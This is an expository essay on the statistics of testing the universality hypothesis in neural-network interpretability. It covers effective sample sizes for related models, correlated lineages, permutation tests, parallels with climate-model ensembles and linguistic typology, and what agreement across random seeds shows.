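# Which trained models count as independent samples in tests of universality

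## What universality claims say, and what it means to sample models

A neural network computes with millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network does its task well. Nobody picks the final values, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the network computes and how, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. One of the field's founding ideas is the universality hypothesis, the claim that different neural networks learn the same internal parts. If the claim is true, researchers can apply an explanation of one network to others instead of redoing much of the work for every new model.

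Researchers test the hypothesis by comparing trained models, and the strength of the evidence depends on which models they compare. Two language models may agree because they learned from the same web pages, or because one learned from the other's answers. Such agreement is real, but it is weak evidence about networks without that shared background.

### Features, circuits and two forms of the claim

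The modern statement of the hypothesis comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about networks that classify images. A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers its units put out for a given input). The essay's best-known example is the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved lines at one orientation. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. The curve detector's circuit connects it to simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, and the strong positive weights between them trace the shape of the curve. Universality is the last of the essay's three claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative.

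Definitions of a feature have shifted a little since then. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more testable definition, in which a structure in the activations counts as a feature if it predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept. This stricter definition makes universality harder to show, because it would no longer be enough to find a pair of units that activate on the same inputs in two models.

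*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) splits the universality hypothesis into a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In the weak form, common principles underlie what networks learn, but any given network implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of finite groups. One such task is clock arithmetic, which here means adding a and b and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. A network can solve this by placing numbers on a circle. It turns a into the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, does the same with b, and combines the results into the cosine and sine for a + b. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is correct. The whole number k sets how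 many times the numbers wind around the circle, and any k from 1 to 112 works. Chughtai and colleagues found a general version of this algorithm across several groups and more than one architecture (the type, number and arrangement of a network's layers). But the networks varied considerably in which building blocks they used (in clock arithmetic, the values of k), how many they used, and the order in which these appeared, even when only the seed changed, the random number that fixes a training run's starting weights. They took this as compelling evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong form. The experiment used only toy networks, so it doesn't establish how far the result extends to large language models.

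Whether two networks count as similar also depends on how finely one describes their circuits. In 2023, researchers reported that networks trained on the same clock-arithmetic data learned entirely different circuits, an apparent counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) revisited the task and found equivalent geometry and topology in the networks' preactivations, the values that enter their nonlinear units. At that level of description, the networks are no longer a counterexample. Neither description is wrong, so a claim that two networks "learn the same thing" has little content unless it specifies the level of description.

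Barez and colleagues define weak universality as models sharing algorithms, and strong universality as their representations approaching one canonical form. As of November 2026, they judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak form. They find less support for the strong form, and that support comes mostly from similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. Chughtai and colleagues define the two forms differently, so two networks with matching representations but different wiring would satisfy strong universality as defined in the 2026 survey and violate it as defined in the 2023 paper.

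Bereska and Gavves limit the strong form to networks trained on similar tasks and data distributions with similar techniques. On this reading, common training data is part of the claim, and a dozen networks trained on one corpus are a fair test of it. Olah and colleagues' wording, "across models and tasks", has no such limit. Common data is a possible confounder for this wider claim, since the networks might agree only because they share a corpus.

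### How researchers compare two models

Five kinds of comparison recur in this literature.

- Neuron activation correlation runs the same inputs through both models and looks, for each neuron in one, for the neuron in the other whose activity rises and falls with it most closely. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this over 100 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads.
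- Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, measures whether two networks agree about which inputs resemble which. With X and Y as the centred activations of the two networks on the same inputs, its linear version is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), a score between 0 and 1.
- Nearest-neighbour overlap lists, for each input, the k inputs closest to it in each network, and averages the share of names that appear on both lists.
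- Matching of sparse-autoencoder features first uses a separate tool, the sparse autoencoder, to split each model's activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and then pairs the features of one model with those of the other.
- Circuit comparison works out how each network performs a task, as in clock arithmetic, and compares the mechanisms.

Similarity measures can disagree about the same models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposed that large models are converging on one representation of reality, adopted nearest-neighbour overlap after CKA showed only a very weak trend. Its cross-modal test used ten neighbours and 1,024 image-and-caption pairs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) criticises people who cite the hypothesis for usually leaving out such details.

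The tools used to compare models also introduce error. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) fitted two autoencoders, differing only in their seed, to the same language model, Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared in both. So when autoencoder features from two different models don't match, some of the mismatch may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

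Chance agreement is another problem, but it has a good remedy. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the inputs of one network so that they no longer correspond to the inputs of the other, recompute the score many times, and keep only the part of the original score that exceeds the shuffled scores. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 1%. For CKA, the chance score grows with the width of the network relative to the number of inputs, so wide networks can score as similar by chance. After the correction, the reported convergence on global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but significant agreement about neighbours remained.

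Gröger and colleagues call the shuffled baseline a null hypothesis of independence, but the word "independence" can mislead. Beating the baseline shows that two sets of activations are related. Two models trained on the same corpus should beat it easily, and the test cannot show whether the corpus, the architecture or some general tendency of neural networks produced the relation.

### Samples without a population

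Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares interpretability research to the study of human cognition. Researchers who study human cognition observe a sample of people and draw inferences about a population, and those inferences are good to the extent that the sample represents the population. Interpretability researchers similarly analyze a few models and hope to learn about language models generally. But they seldom specify the population they have in mind or explain why they picked those models, and it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. So when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2, there is no settled basis for saying which other models should have it.

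Trott defines a model instance, the individual member of such a population, as one trained network, fixed by its architecture A, its starting weights θ and its training data D. Two instances can differ in one or more of these. He allows for further dimensions, such as the prompts that researchers use. Gurnee and colleagues had made a compatible point a year earlier, that universality is always relative to some dimension of variation, and a study has to vary something before it can find that a feature survives the change.

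Universality claims are about models nobody has examined yet, so the objection that interpretability need not generalise doesn't apply to them. The objection is that an engineer who wants to know whether one deployed model is safe cares only about that model, and automated tools may make it easy to examine each new one from scratch. Trott replies that the field's stated ambitions are general, citing Olah and colleagues, who imagined a "periodic table" of visual features if universality held in its strongest sense. That seems to me too strong a description of the whole field. He adds that even with full automation, somebody would still need a theory of which models resemble which to make sense of the results.

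Trott also raises a harder problem for his own work, which is that existing models are not a representative sample of possible models. Companies and laboratories built them for commercial or research purposes, and hardly anyone tried to cover the range of possibilities. Even testing every public model would not show that a finding holds for networks in general. Trott does not solve this problem, and his own experiment covers only the narrowest population available, Pythia language models of different seeds and sizes trained on the same data. He does distinguish five respects in which two circuits can match: their function, their position within the network, when they develop during training, their relations to other components, and their geometry.

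How informative a set of models is depends on the population it is meant to represent. Suppose a laboratory trains twenty networks of one architecture on one collection of English web text, each from a different seed. These networks are a reasonably large sample of what this architecture and text can produce. But if the population is all networks that predict language, the sample includes only one architecture A and one dataset D, with twenty values of the parameters θ.

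### Three meanings of "independent"

Papers on universality often describe their models as independently trained. The phrase can mean at least three things.

Models are most often called independent when they have separate starting weights. In *Convergent Learning*, an early study of whether networks learn the same representations, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random initialisations and called them independently trained. All four had the same architecture and learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so the description is accurate as long as "independently" refers to the starting weights.

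In a much more demanding sense, two models are independent only if they share nothing that could make them agree. Strictly speaking, no pair of networks meets this standard, since nearly all networks learn by some form of gradient descent from data that people recorded about the same world. A believer in universality also wouldn't want to remove every shared cause, because the structure of the world is one of the things that might make networks converge. In practice, the question is which causes two models share, and whether those causes would also be present in the networks the conclusion is supposed to cover.

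In the remaining sense, a new model provides independent evidence for universality if its result can rule out a rival explanation that earlier results did not. Olah and colleagues describe a case where correlation cannot do this. A detector for fur texture in one network and a detector for dog bodies in another could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. More correlations on the same photographs would not rule out that possibility.

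Two models can have independent starting weights without having independent causes or providing independent evidence. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a GPT-2 model that is active in medical text. Suppose two language models, trained from different seeds on one corpus with many medical abstracts, both develop such a neuron. Their starting weights are independent, but the shared corpus may have caused the neuron in both. One explanation is that networks generally form a medical neuron when they learn English. Another is that this corpus produces one because of its unusual contents. If the second model has a 90% chance of having the neuron under either explanation, finding it there multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9 = 1. The finding therefore doesn't favor either explanation, and neither would finding the neuron in more models trained on the same corpus from other seeds.

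The second model does count heavily against a different rival explanation, that the neuron was an accident of the first model's starting weights. Evidence is independent in this last sense only relative to a particular rival, so two models can share a good deal and still help decide between the explanations at issue. A network trained on a corpus with few medical texts would do so here, even if it had the same architecture as the others. If it had an 80% chance of having the neuron under the general explanation and a 10% chance under the corpus explanation, finding the neuron would multiply the odds in favor of the general explanation by eight. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false, and the second seed is not a severe test of the general explanation.

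Which rivals deserve attention depends on what the models share. Trott's three ingredients cover most of the ground, though they do not list everything separately. A tokenizer can count as part of the architecture or of the data, and a parent model can enter through the starting weights or through the training text. Five shared causes matter most:

- Training data. Models that learn from the same texts or images may reproduce the same regularities. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that the internal structure of networks mainly reflects the structure of their data, in which case researchers who study networks may ultimately be studying data.
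- The tokenizer, the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens. Some methods require a common one: Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared only models with the same tokenizer, because they paired features by their activity on the same tokens.
- Architecture, which limits the computations a network can carry out and may make some of them easier to learn than others.
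- Weights. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning a base model, which means training an already trained network further. Two such models can inherit a feature from the same parent without either having learned it anew.
- A teacher. In distillation a student model trains on the outputs of another model, so that two students of one teacher may agree because both imitate it, even if their own starting weights had nothing in common.

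## How to count the evidence from related models

A second model trained on the same corpus as the first usually adds some evidence about networks in general, though less than an unrelated model would. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent models that would give as precise an estimate as the related models do. The only inputs to the formula are the correlations between the models, but these are harder to obtain, and one of them cannot be estimated from the sample.

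### Deriving the effective sample size

Suppose a researcher scores each model for some feature, for example 1 if the model has it and 0 if it doesn't. The scores have mean μ and variance σ² in the population of interest. The researcher estimates μ by averaging the scores of n models.

With independent models, the variance of that average is σ²/n. Now let any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum consists of n variances of σ² each, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of models. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

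(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A sample of N independent models would have variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, this expression equals n, and if ρ is 1, it equals 1 however many models there are. For values in between, it approaches 1/ρ as n grows but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models count as 1.8 independent models, a hundred count as 1.98, and no number counts as more than two.

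We can write each score as μ + c + e, where c is the effect of whatever the models share and e is specific to that model. The effect c is the same for every model and has variance ρσ². Averaging over more models shrinks the average of the e terms towards zero but doesn't change c, which is why there is a ceiling.

The correlation ρ is defined over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole sampling process, each with a new corpus and new versions of everything else the models share. It is high if two models from the same repetition tend to fall on the same side of μ. ρ is easy to confuse with a similarity score such as CKA, which instead compares how two networks respond to the same inputs.

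### Models that come in lineages

Real collections of models are clumped. Some models have a common ancestor, through inherited weights or through training on another model's outputs, and form a lineage. Let there be L lineages of m models each, with correlation ρw between two models of one lineage and ρb between models of different lineages. Each model then has m − 1 close relatives and m(L − 1) more distant ones, and the same derivation gives

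effective sample size = Lm / (1 + (m − 1)ρw + m(L − 1)ρb)

If the correlation is ρw = 0.8 within a lineage and ρb = 0.1 between lineages (values invented for illustration), twenty models in four lineages of five count as 20/(1 + 3.2 + 1.5), or about 3.5 independent models. Eight models from eight different lineages count as 8/(1 + 0.7), or about 4.7, so the smaller collection is more informative.

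| Lineages | Models in each | Total models | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 4 | no limit | no limit | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 4.7 |
| no limit | 1 | no limit | 10 |

One model from each of the four lineages counts as 3.1 independent models, so the other sixteen add only about 0.4. Six unrelated models provide more evidence than any number of models from four lineages. If 18 of the 20 models have the feature, the standard error on that 90% is about 16 percentage points with an effective sample of 3.5, compared with about 7 if all 20 were independent.

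The formula assumes lineages of equal size. When one lineage is much larger than the others, the plain average is also biased towards that lineage's results, and a wider error bar does not correct the bias.

An effective sample size measures only precision. In the medical neuron example, the network trained on few medical texts would add at most one to the effective sample size, but it could decide between two explanations by itself.

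### Measured counts

Two studies from 2026 estimate how many independent models a real collection counts as. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, examined 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from eight families, each with its own architecture and training recipe. Bugaud measured each model's accuracy on each of 20,001 questions and correlated the results for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. The largest family, Qwen2.5-VL, supplied five of the 17 models, and at a correlation of 0.67, five models count as only 1.4 independent ones.

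Bugaud reports 2.86 effective voters for the whole collection, and between 2.5 and 3.6 across three sets of questions. This figure is a participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues (the amounts of variation along its separate directions) divided by the sum of their squares. For a correlation matrix, it equals n/(1 + (n − 1)q), where q is the average *squared* correlation between models. Squaring reduces a correlation of 0.5 to 0.25, so the participation ratio is higher than the effective sample size. Bugaud's correlations average about 0.55 over all pairs, which gives about 1.75 in the effective sample size formula. So 2.86 is a reasonable estimate of how many different patterns of success and failure the models have between them, but it overstates how much averaging them would reduce error.

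In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) studied a task without a single right answer. They asked 16 language models from ten families to write clinical readings of 15 invented psychotherapy cases, and analysed 7,082 of the resulting texts. They used a separate model to turn each text into a vector, then computed the similarity between every two texts about the same case. They summarised these similarities with the Vendi Score, which is also computed from eigenvalues. It is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy after they are rescaled to add up to one. The average score was 1.69, on a scale where sixteen identical texts would score 1 and sixteen texts with nothing in common would score 16.

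That number is partly a result of the set-up. All the models received the same case and instructions and wrote in the same language and format, so their texts were bound to resemble one another. A better baseline is 1.43, the score from running one model repeatedly on the same case. Compared with that baseline, using sixteen models added about 0.25 to the effective number of voices.

Both studies measure models' outputs (answers, errors and texts), not their internal features, so their counts don't apply to internal features. Two models can reach the same wrong answer through different circuits, or share a circuit and still write differently because of later training. An effective sample size applies only to a particular measurement, so the same 17 models could count as three independent samples for their errors and ten for some circuit.

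### Pairs of models are not separate observations

Comparisons of networks usually produce a score for each pair of models. Twenty models make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, but the 190 scores are not independent observations, because each model contributes to 19 of them. If one model has unusual representations, all 19 of its scores will be lower.

Suppose, as a simple case, that the score for models i and j is μ + aᵢ + aⱼ, where each a measures how well that model tends to match others and has variance α². One score has variance 2α², and the average over all pairs has variance 4α²/n, the same as the average of n/2 independent scores. The average of the 190 scores from twenty independent models is therefore only as precise as the average of ten independent scores. Noise specific to each pair makes the loss less severe, but as long as models differ in how well they tend to match others, precision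 in a large collection grows with the number of models, not the number of pairs.

Bugaud uses a Mann-Whitney test to compare within-family and between-family correlations over all 136 pairs of models, and reports p < 0.001. The test assumes independent observations, but ten of the 15 within-family pairs come from one family, Qwen2.5-VL, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The gap may well be real, since a clustering method without access to the family labels partly recovered them.

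A permutation test avoids the problem if it shuffles whole models. If ten of the twenty models use one tokenizer and ten use another, a researcher can test whether models with the same tokenizer match better. The researcher computes the average score of same-tokenizer pairs minus the average score of the other pairs, then randomly shuffles the tokenizer labels among the twenty models, leaves all 190 scores as they are, and recomputes the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, with a difference at least as large as the real one. Each model keeps all 19 of its scores when its label changes, so the shuffled data preserve the dependence between pairs. Shuffling the 190 scores individually would destroy that dependence and could make a chance difference look significant.

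Sometimes even a whole model is too small a unit to shuffle. If the twenty models form four lineages and the five models in each lineage share a tokenizer, the researcher has to shuffle lineages. There are only three ways to divide four lineages into two pairs, so the p-value can't fall below 1/3, however many models each lineage contains. This limit reflects how little four lineages can establish about tokenizers.

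What to shuffle in a permutation test depends on the claim. Gröger and colleagues shuffle inputs, which is the right way to test whether two given networks are related at all. Vega-Barbas and colleagues tested whether some of their sixteen models stray further from the group than others, so they shuffled the model labels among the texts about each case. None of 99,999 shuffles produced a difference as large as the observed one, which is strong evidence that those sixteen models differ from one another. The test does not establish how models from a new family would behave, and the researchers call their evidence on families thin because it rests on five pairs of related models.

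### A cause that every model shares

The formula for lineages contains two correlations, but a sample can provide information about only one of them. We can see why by writing each score as the sum of four parts, μ + c + l + e. The effect c is shared by every model in the sample, l is shared by the models in one lineage, and e is specific to one model. The variances of c, l and e are ρbσ², (ρw − ρb)σ² and (1 − ρw)σ², which in the example above are 0.1σ², 0.7σ² and 0.2σ².

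The researcher can estimate the 0.2σ² from differences between members of one lineage, and then the 0.7σ² from differences between lineages. But c shifts every score in the sample by the same amount, so it cancels out of any difference between models and can't be estimated this way. The sample mean therefore estimates μ + c, although the researcher wants μ.

In this example, the true variance of the mean is 0.285σ². A researcher who ignores the lineages would, on average, estimate it at 0.04σ², and one who corrects for them perfectly would estimate it at 0.185σ². The remaining 0.1σ² comes from the cause that all twenty models share, so adding more models of the same kinds would not reduce it.

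The shared cause is a problem only for conclusions that also cover models without it. If the conclusion is only about transformers trained on English web text, the effects of the architecture and the training data are part of μ.

Climate scientists have worked on this problem for years, because they also rely on collections of models that share code, methods and gaps in knowledge. Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, considered 15 climate models' predictions of temperatures in the United Kingdom. They showed that if all pairs of models have the same correlation r, one should divide the usual estimate of the variance by 1 − r, because whatever the models share does not contribute to the spread between them. The estimate doubles at r = 0.5 and quadruples at r = 0.75.

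Jewson and Hawkins did not estimate r, which they considered effectively impossible with the models available. They tried four values and said the true value might be as high as 0.99. Estimating r would require predictions that can later be compared with the real climate. Networks have no such external standard for which features they should contain, and the nearest equivalent is a network that lacks the shared cause.

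Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, describe two common ways of reading such a collection. The first treats each model as the truth plus its own error, which implies that adding models is enough to make the estimate more precise. The second treats the real climate as one more model from the same population. Both leave out errors shared by all the models. Their method allows for these errors by multiplying the models' spread by a factor κ. Users have to choose κ by judgement, because estimating it would require an extremely long record of observations. Interpretability researchers could similarly state their conclusions for several assumed values of ρb.

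The same paper uses the phrase "ensembles of opportunity" for collections that nobody designed to cover the range of possible models. Trott makes much the same complaint about public language models.

Including related models can also change the estimate itself. In *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2022) wanted to treat climate models as interchangeable draws from one distribution, which requires each model to be about equally similar to every other. The available models did not meet this condition, because some research centres submit several versions of one model and some borrow whole atmosphere or ocean components from other centres. So the researchers selected 13 models with few components in common. Under a moderate-emissions scenario, they estimated a probability of 0.72 that warming exceeds 2.0 K in 2100. With all 24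 usable models, the probability rose to 0.85.

The larger set included extra versions of the two selected models with the strongest warming from carbon dioxide, and these raised the result. Some of the other additions also tended to raise it, so duplication does not explain the whole change. The median estimate of warming by the end of the century rose only from 1.5 to 1.6 K. That small shift was enough to greatly change the chance of crossing a threshold, and a claim that "most networks" have some feature is also a claim about a threshold.

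### Languages of one family

Linguists also look for universals, such as the claim that languages that put the object before the verb tend to put words like "with" and "in" after the noun. But languages inherit much of their grammar. Spanish and Portuguese share many features because both descend from Latin, so they don't count as two separate confirmations of a universal. Linguists call this Galton's problem, and it also arises when neighbouring languages borrow from each other.

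The oldest remedy is to pick one language per family. A variant keeps all the languages but gives each family the same total weight. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) uses a sample of 1,626 languages from 175 lineages. In that sample, 54% of languages put the verb before the object and also use prepositions, as English does. The figure drops to 28% when every lineage has equal weight, because a few large families happen to have this word order and many small ones do not.

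Equal weights do not explain why a pattern is common, though. Jäger and Wahle list three possible reasons, taken from the linguist Elena Maslova: languages may change towards the pattern more often than away from it, ancestors with the pattern may have had more descendants, or an early ancestor may have had the pattern by accident and its descendants kept it. Only the first would reveal something general about language.

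All three have counterparts among neural networks. Training may push networks towards a feature wherever they start, which is the kind of convergence that universality claims are about. A base model that has the feature may have many fine-tuned descendants. Or the feature may come from an early choice, such as a corpus or an architecture, that nearly everyone copied.

To tell these reasons apart, linguists reconstruct family trees and check whether two traits change together along the branches. Jäger (2026) does this for two correlations in *Computational Typology*. The first is that languages with more prefixes also tend to have prepositions, with a correlation of 0.79 when 422 languages are treated as independent. The correlation remains positive between families and along the branches, where languages that became more prefixing also tended to become more prepositional (a correlation of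 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.62). The second is that languages with more speakers seem to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 over 1,182 languages. This pattern appears between families but not along the branches, where the correlation is −0.04 and its interval includes zero. Jäger concludes that the number of speakers does not directly affect the number of sounds, and that some third factor connected with geography and historical accident influences both.

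*Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) applied such methods to 191 proposed linguistic universals. When the researchers treated languages as independent data points, 174 of the universals (91%) had statistical support. Controlling for ancestry and geography reduced the number to 89 (47%). Sixty of those (31% of the original 191) also passed a second test, for whether the two traits linked by the universal evolve together.

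Nearly all the universals had looked well supported at the start, but the correction for ancestry affected some kinds much more than others. Of 30 universals about hierarchies, such as the rule that a language with a special form for two things also has a plural, 24 passed both tests, which left that group in better standing than before. Of 72 that link word order to some other part of grammar, only eight passed both.

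### Dependence or convergence

Correlation between models lowers the effective sample size, but universality also predicts that models will agree. If networks with nothing in common all gave the same answers, their answers would correlate perfectly, and Bugaud's method would count them as a single voter. This is right for combining their votes, since a hundred models that make the same mistakes are no better than one. It would be perverse in a test of universality, because the discount would be greatest when the hypothesis was true.

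Part of the trouble is that Bugaud's correlation is different from the ρ in the formula. Bugaud's is measured across questions, and is high when two models succeed and fail on the same ones. ρ is defined over imagined repetitions of the sampling, and is high when shared causes push two models' scores away from the population mean together. If every network in a population has a feature, every score is 1, and shared causes cannot move any score away from the mean. True universality therefore raises μ without changing ρ. So a researcher should not use the measured similarity between models as ρ and then conclude that the similarity is weak evidence.

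This removes a confusion, but μ and c still can't be separated using any one sample. They appear only as a sum, so high agreement may come from either.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Restricting the count to errors matters because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

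Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicts this agreement. Models agreed more when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were more accurate. The effect of accuracy remained with company and, where known, architecture held fixed. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two average ones. On the larger leaderboard, accuracy had the smallest effect, at about 5 points, compared with about 7 for a shared company and 8 for a shared architecture.

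Accurate models, then, make similar errors even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. One possible explanation is convergence, in which better models approach the same solution and fail where it fails. Another is dependence, since the companies with the most accurate models may train on much the same text. A company's name also doesn't reliably indicate a model's origins. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, with no publicly stated connection between the two.

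The questions themselves could also explain why models make the same errors. Accurate models miss mainly the hard questions, which may each have one especially tempting wrong option. And if the answer key contains mistakes, good models will be marked wrong on the same questions for giving the correct answer.

The two main readings of agreement between models predict different patterns when overlap in training data varies. If shared data produce the agreement, it should rise with that overlap among equally accurate models and mostly vanish where there is none. If convergence produces it, agreement should rise with accuracy even among models with no training data in common. Kim and colleagues' result is compatible with both readings. They do not report overlap in training data as a predictor, and for many commercial models no outsider could measure it.

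Researchers who study networks can train new ones and decide what they will share, whereas linguists cannot create a new language family. Starting each network from fresh weights rules out inheritance from a parent model. Seeing a feature form separately in each run is then like seeing two traits change together on separate branches of a family tree. If all the runs use the same corpus, however, the corpus could still explain the feature.

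What the models agree on can also help show whether they are independent. If separately trained networks all place numbers on circles when doing clock arithmetic, the task may be the reason. But nothing in the task favours one winding number k over another, so if the networks also used the same k much more often than chance allows, one would look for something other than the task that they had in common.

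## What agreement across random seeds can show

The easiest way to get a second model is to repeat the first model's training with a different random seed. The two models differ almost only by chance, so comparing them shows how much of what a network learns depends on its random start.

### What a seed changes

A seed often sets the order in which the network sees its data, as well as its starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents a public collection of such models, with nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same code, architecture, tokenizer, training schedule and other settings, and the same 300 billion tokens of English documents. Each new seed changed the starting weights and the shuffle of the documents. Because the program joins the shuffled documents and cuts them into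 sequences of fixed length, each model also read slightly different sequences.

Even so, the models behave differently. On multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers in accuracy, and only those two had sudden spikes in training loss. A researcher who had trained only one of those two would have studied an unusual model without knowing it.

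Agreement can also increase during training. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differ in starting weights, data order or the subset of data used. The variants' output distributions differ but grow more similar over training.

### Few single neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They kept the architecture and data the same because this is the most favourable case for agreement, and so gives a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect after larger changes. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models, and averaged the four values. Because some neuron among thousands will usually match fairly well by chance, they repeated the search after randomly mixing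 the neurons within each layer of the other models, and subtracted that result. They called a neuron universal if the remainder was above 0.5.

About 1.3% of neurons counted as universal in both GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them. For the universal neurons, the highest and lowest of the four correlations, one with each other model, differed by only about 0.1 on average.

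Most of the universal neurons have a clear function. Many activate on one particular word or piece of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to tokens starting with that letter. Others track the previous token, the position in the text, or a topic. A neuron for a particular token can only form if the tokenizer produces that token, so some of this agreement may come from the tokenizer and corpus that all five models share.

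The models agree more at a coarser level. Past the middle of the network, neurons that make some group of tokens more likely become increasingly common. Near the end, neurons that make tokens less likely outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five GPT-2 medium models, and largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five small models through training, using 5 million tokens instead of 100 million. They counted 4.7% of neurons as universal a quarter of the way through training and 5.7% at three quarters. The 5.7% becomes 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cut-off of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues had acknowledged that no principled cut-off exists, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparing models at the same cut-off.

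More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Nandan and colleagues conclude that these neurons emerge early. But their first checkpoint comes after 100,000 steps, by which time most of the universal neurons already existed, so the study can't show when they formed.

Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the neurons are nearly useless. That is hard to believe, so it is safer to conclude only that the universal neurons matter to the models' predictions.

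### Heads that form at the same time but in different places

Trott measured how strongly each attention head attends to the token immediately before the current one. Attention heads let a transformer bring in information from earlier tokens. He tested nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training, using ten English stories.

Heads of this kind appeared at about the same time in all 36 models, typically between steps 512 and 2,000. Larger models developed them slightly earlier, and the heads' attention to the previous token rose faster and peaked higher. Their position was less regular. In the smallest models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 or in layer 4, depending on the seed. (The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so only the layer is worth comparing.)

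Trott also correlated the models' developmental curves. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The similar timing is more informative, since the largest models have almost thirty times as many parameters as the smallest. But all 36 models were trained on the same corpus with the same batch size and similar schedules, which could be enough to determine the timing. Trott identified the heads only by where they attend, and did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions.

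### Differences that a rotation removes

Some disagreements between seeds are only differences in coordinates. A transformer passes information from layer to layer in a list of numbers called the residual stream. Rotating the space of these numbers and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. So two networks may store the same information in different directions.

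McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's activations and used it to reconstruct those of the others. The score was explained variance, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Mean scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and were negative in all the later ones. McCann then repeated the test after applying the single rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's, and the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

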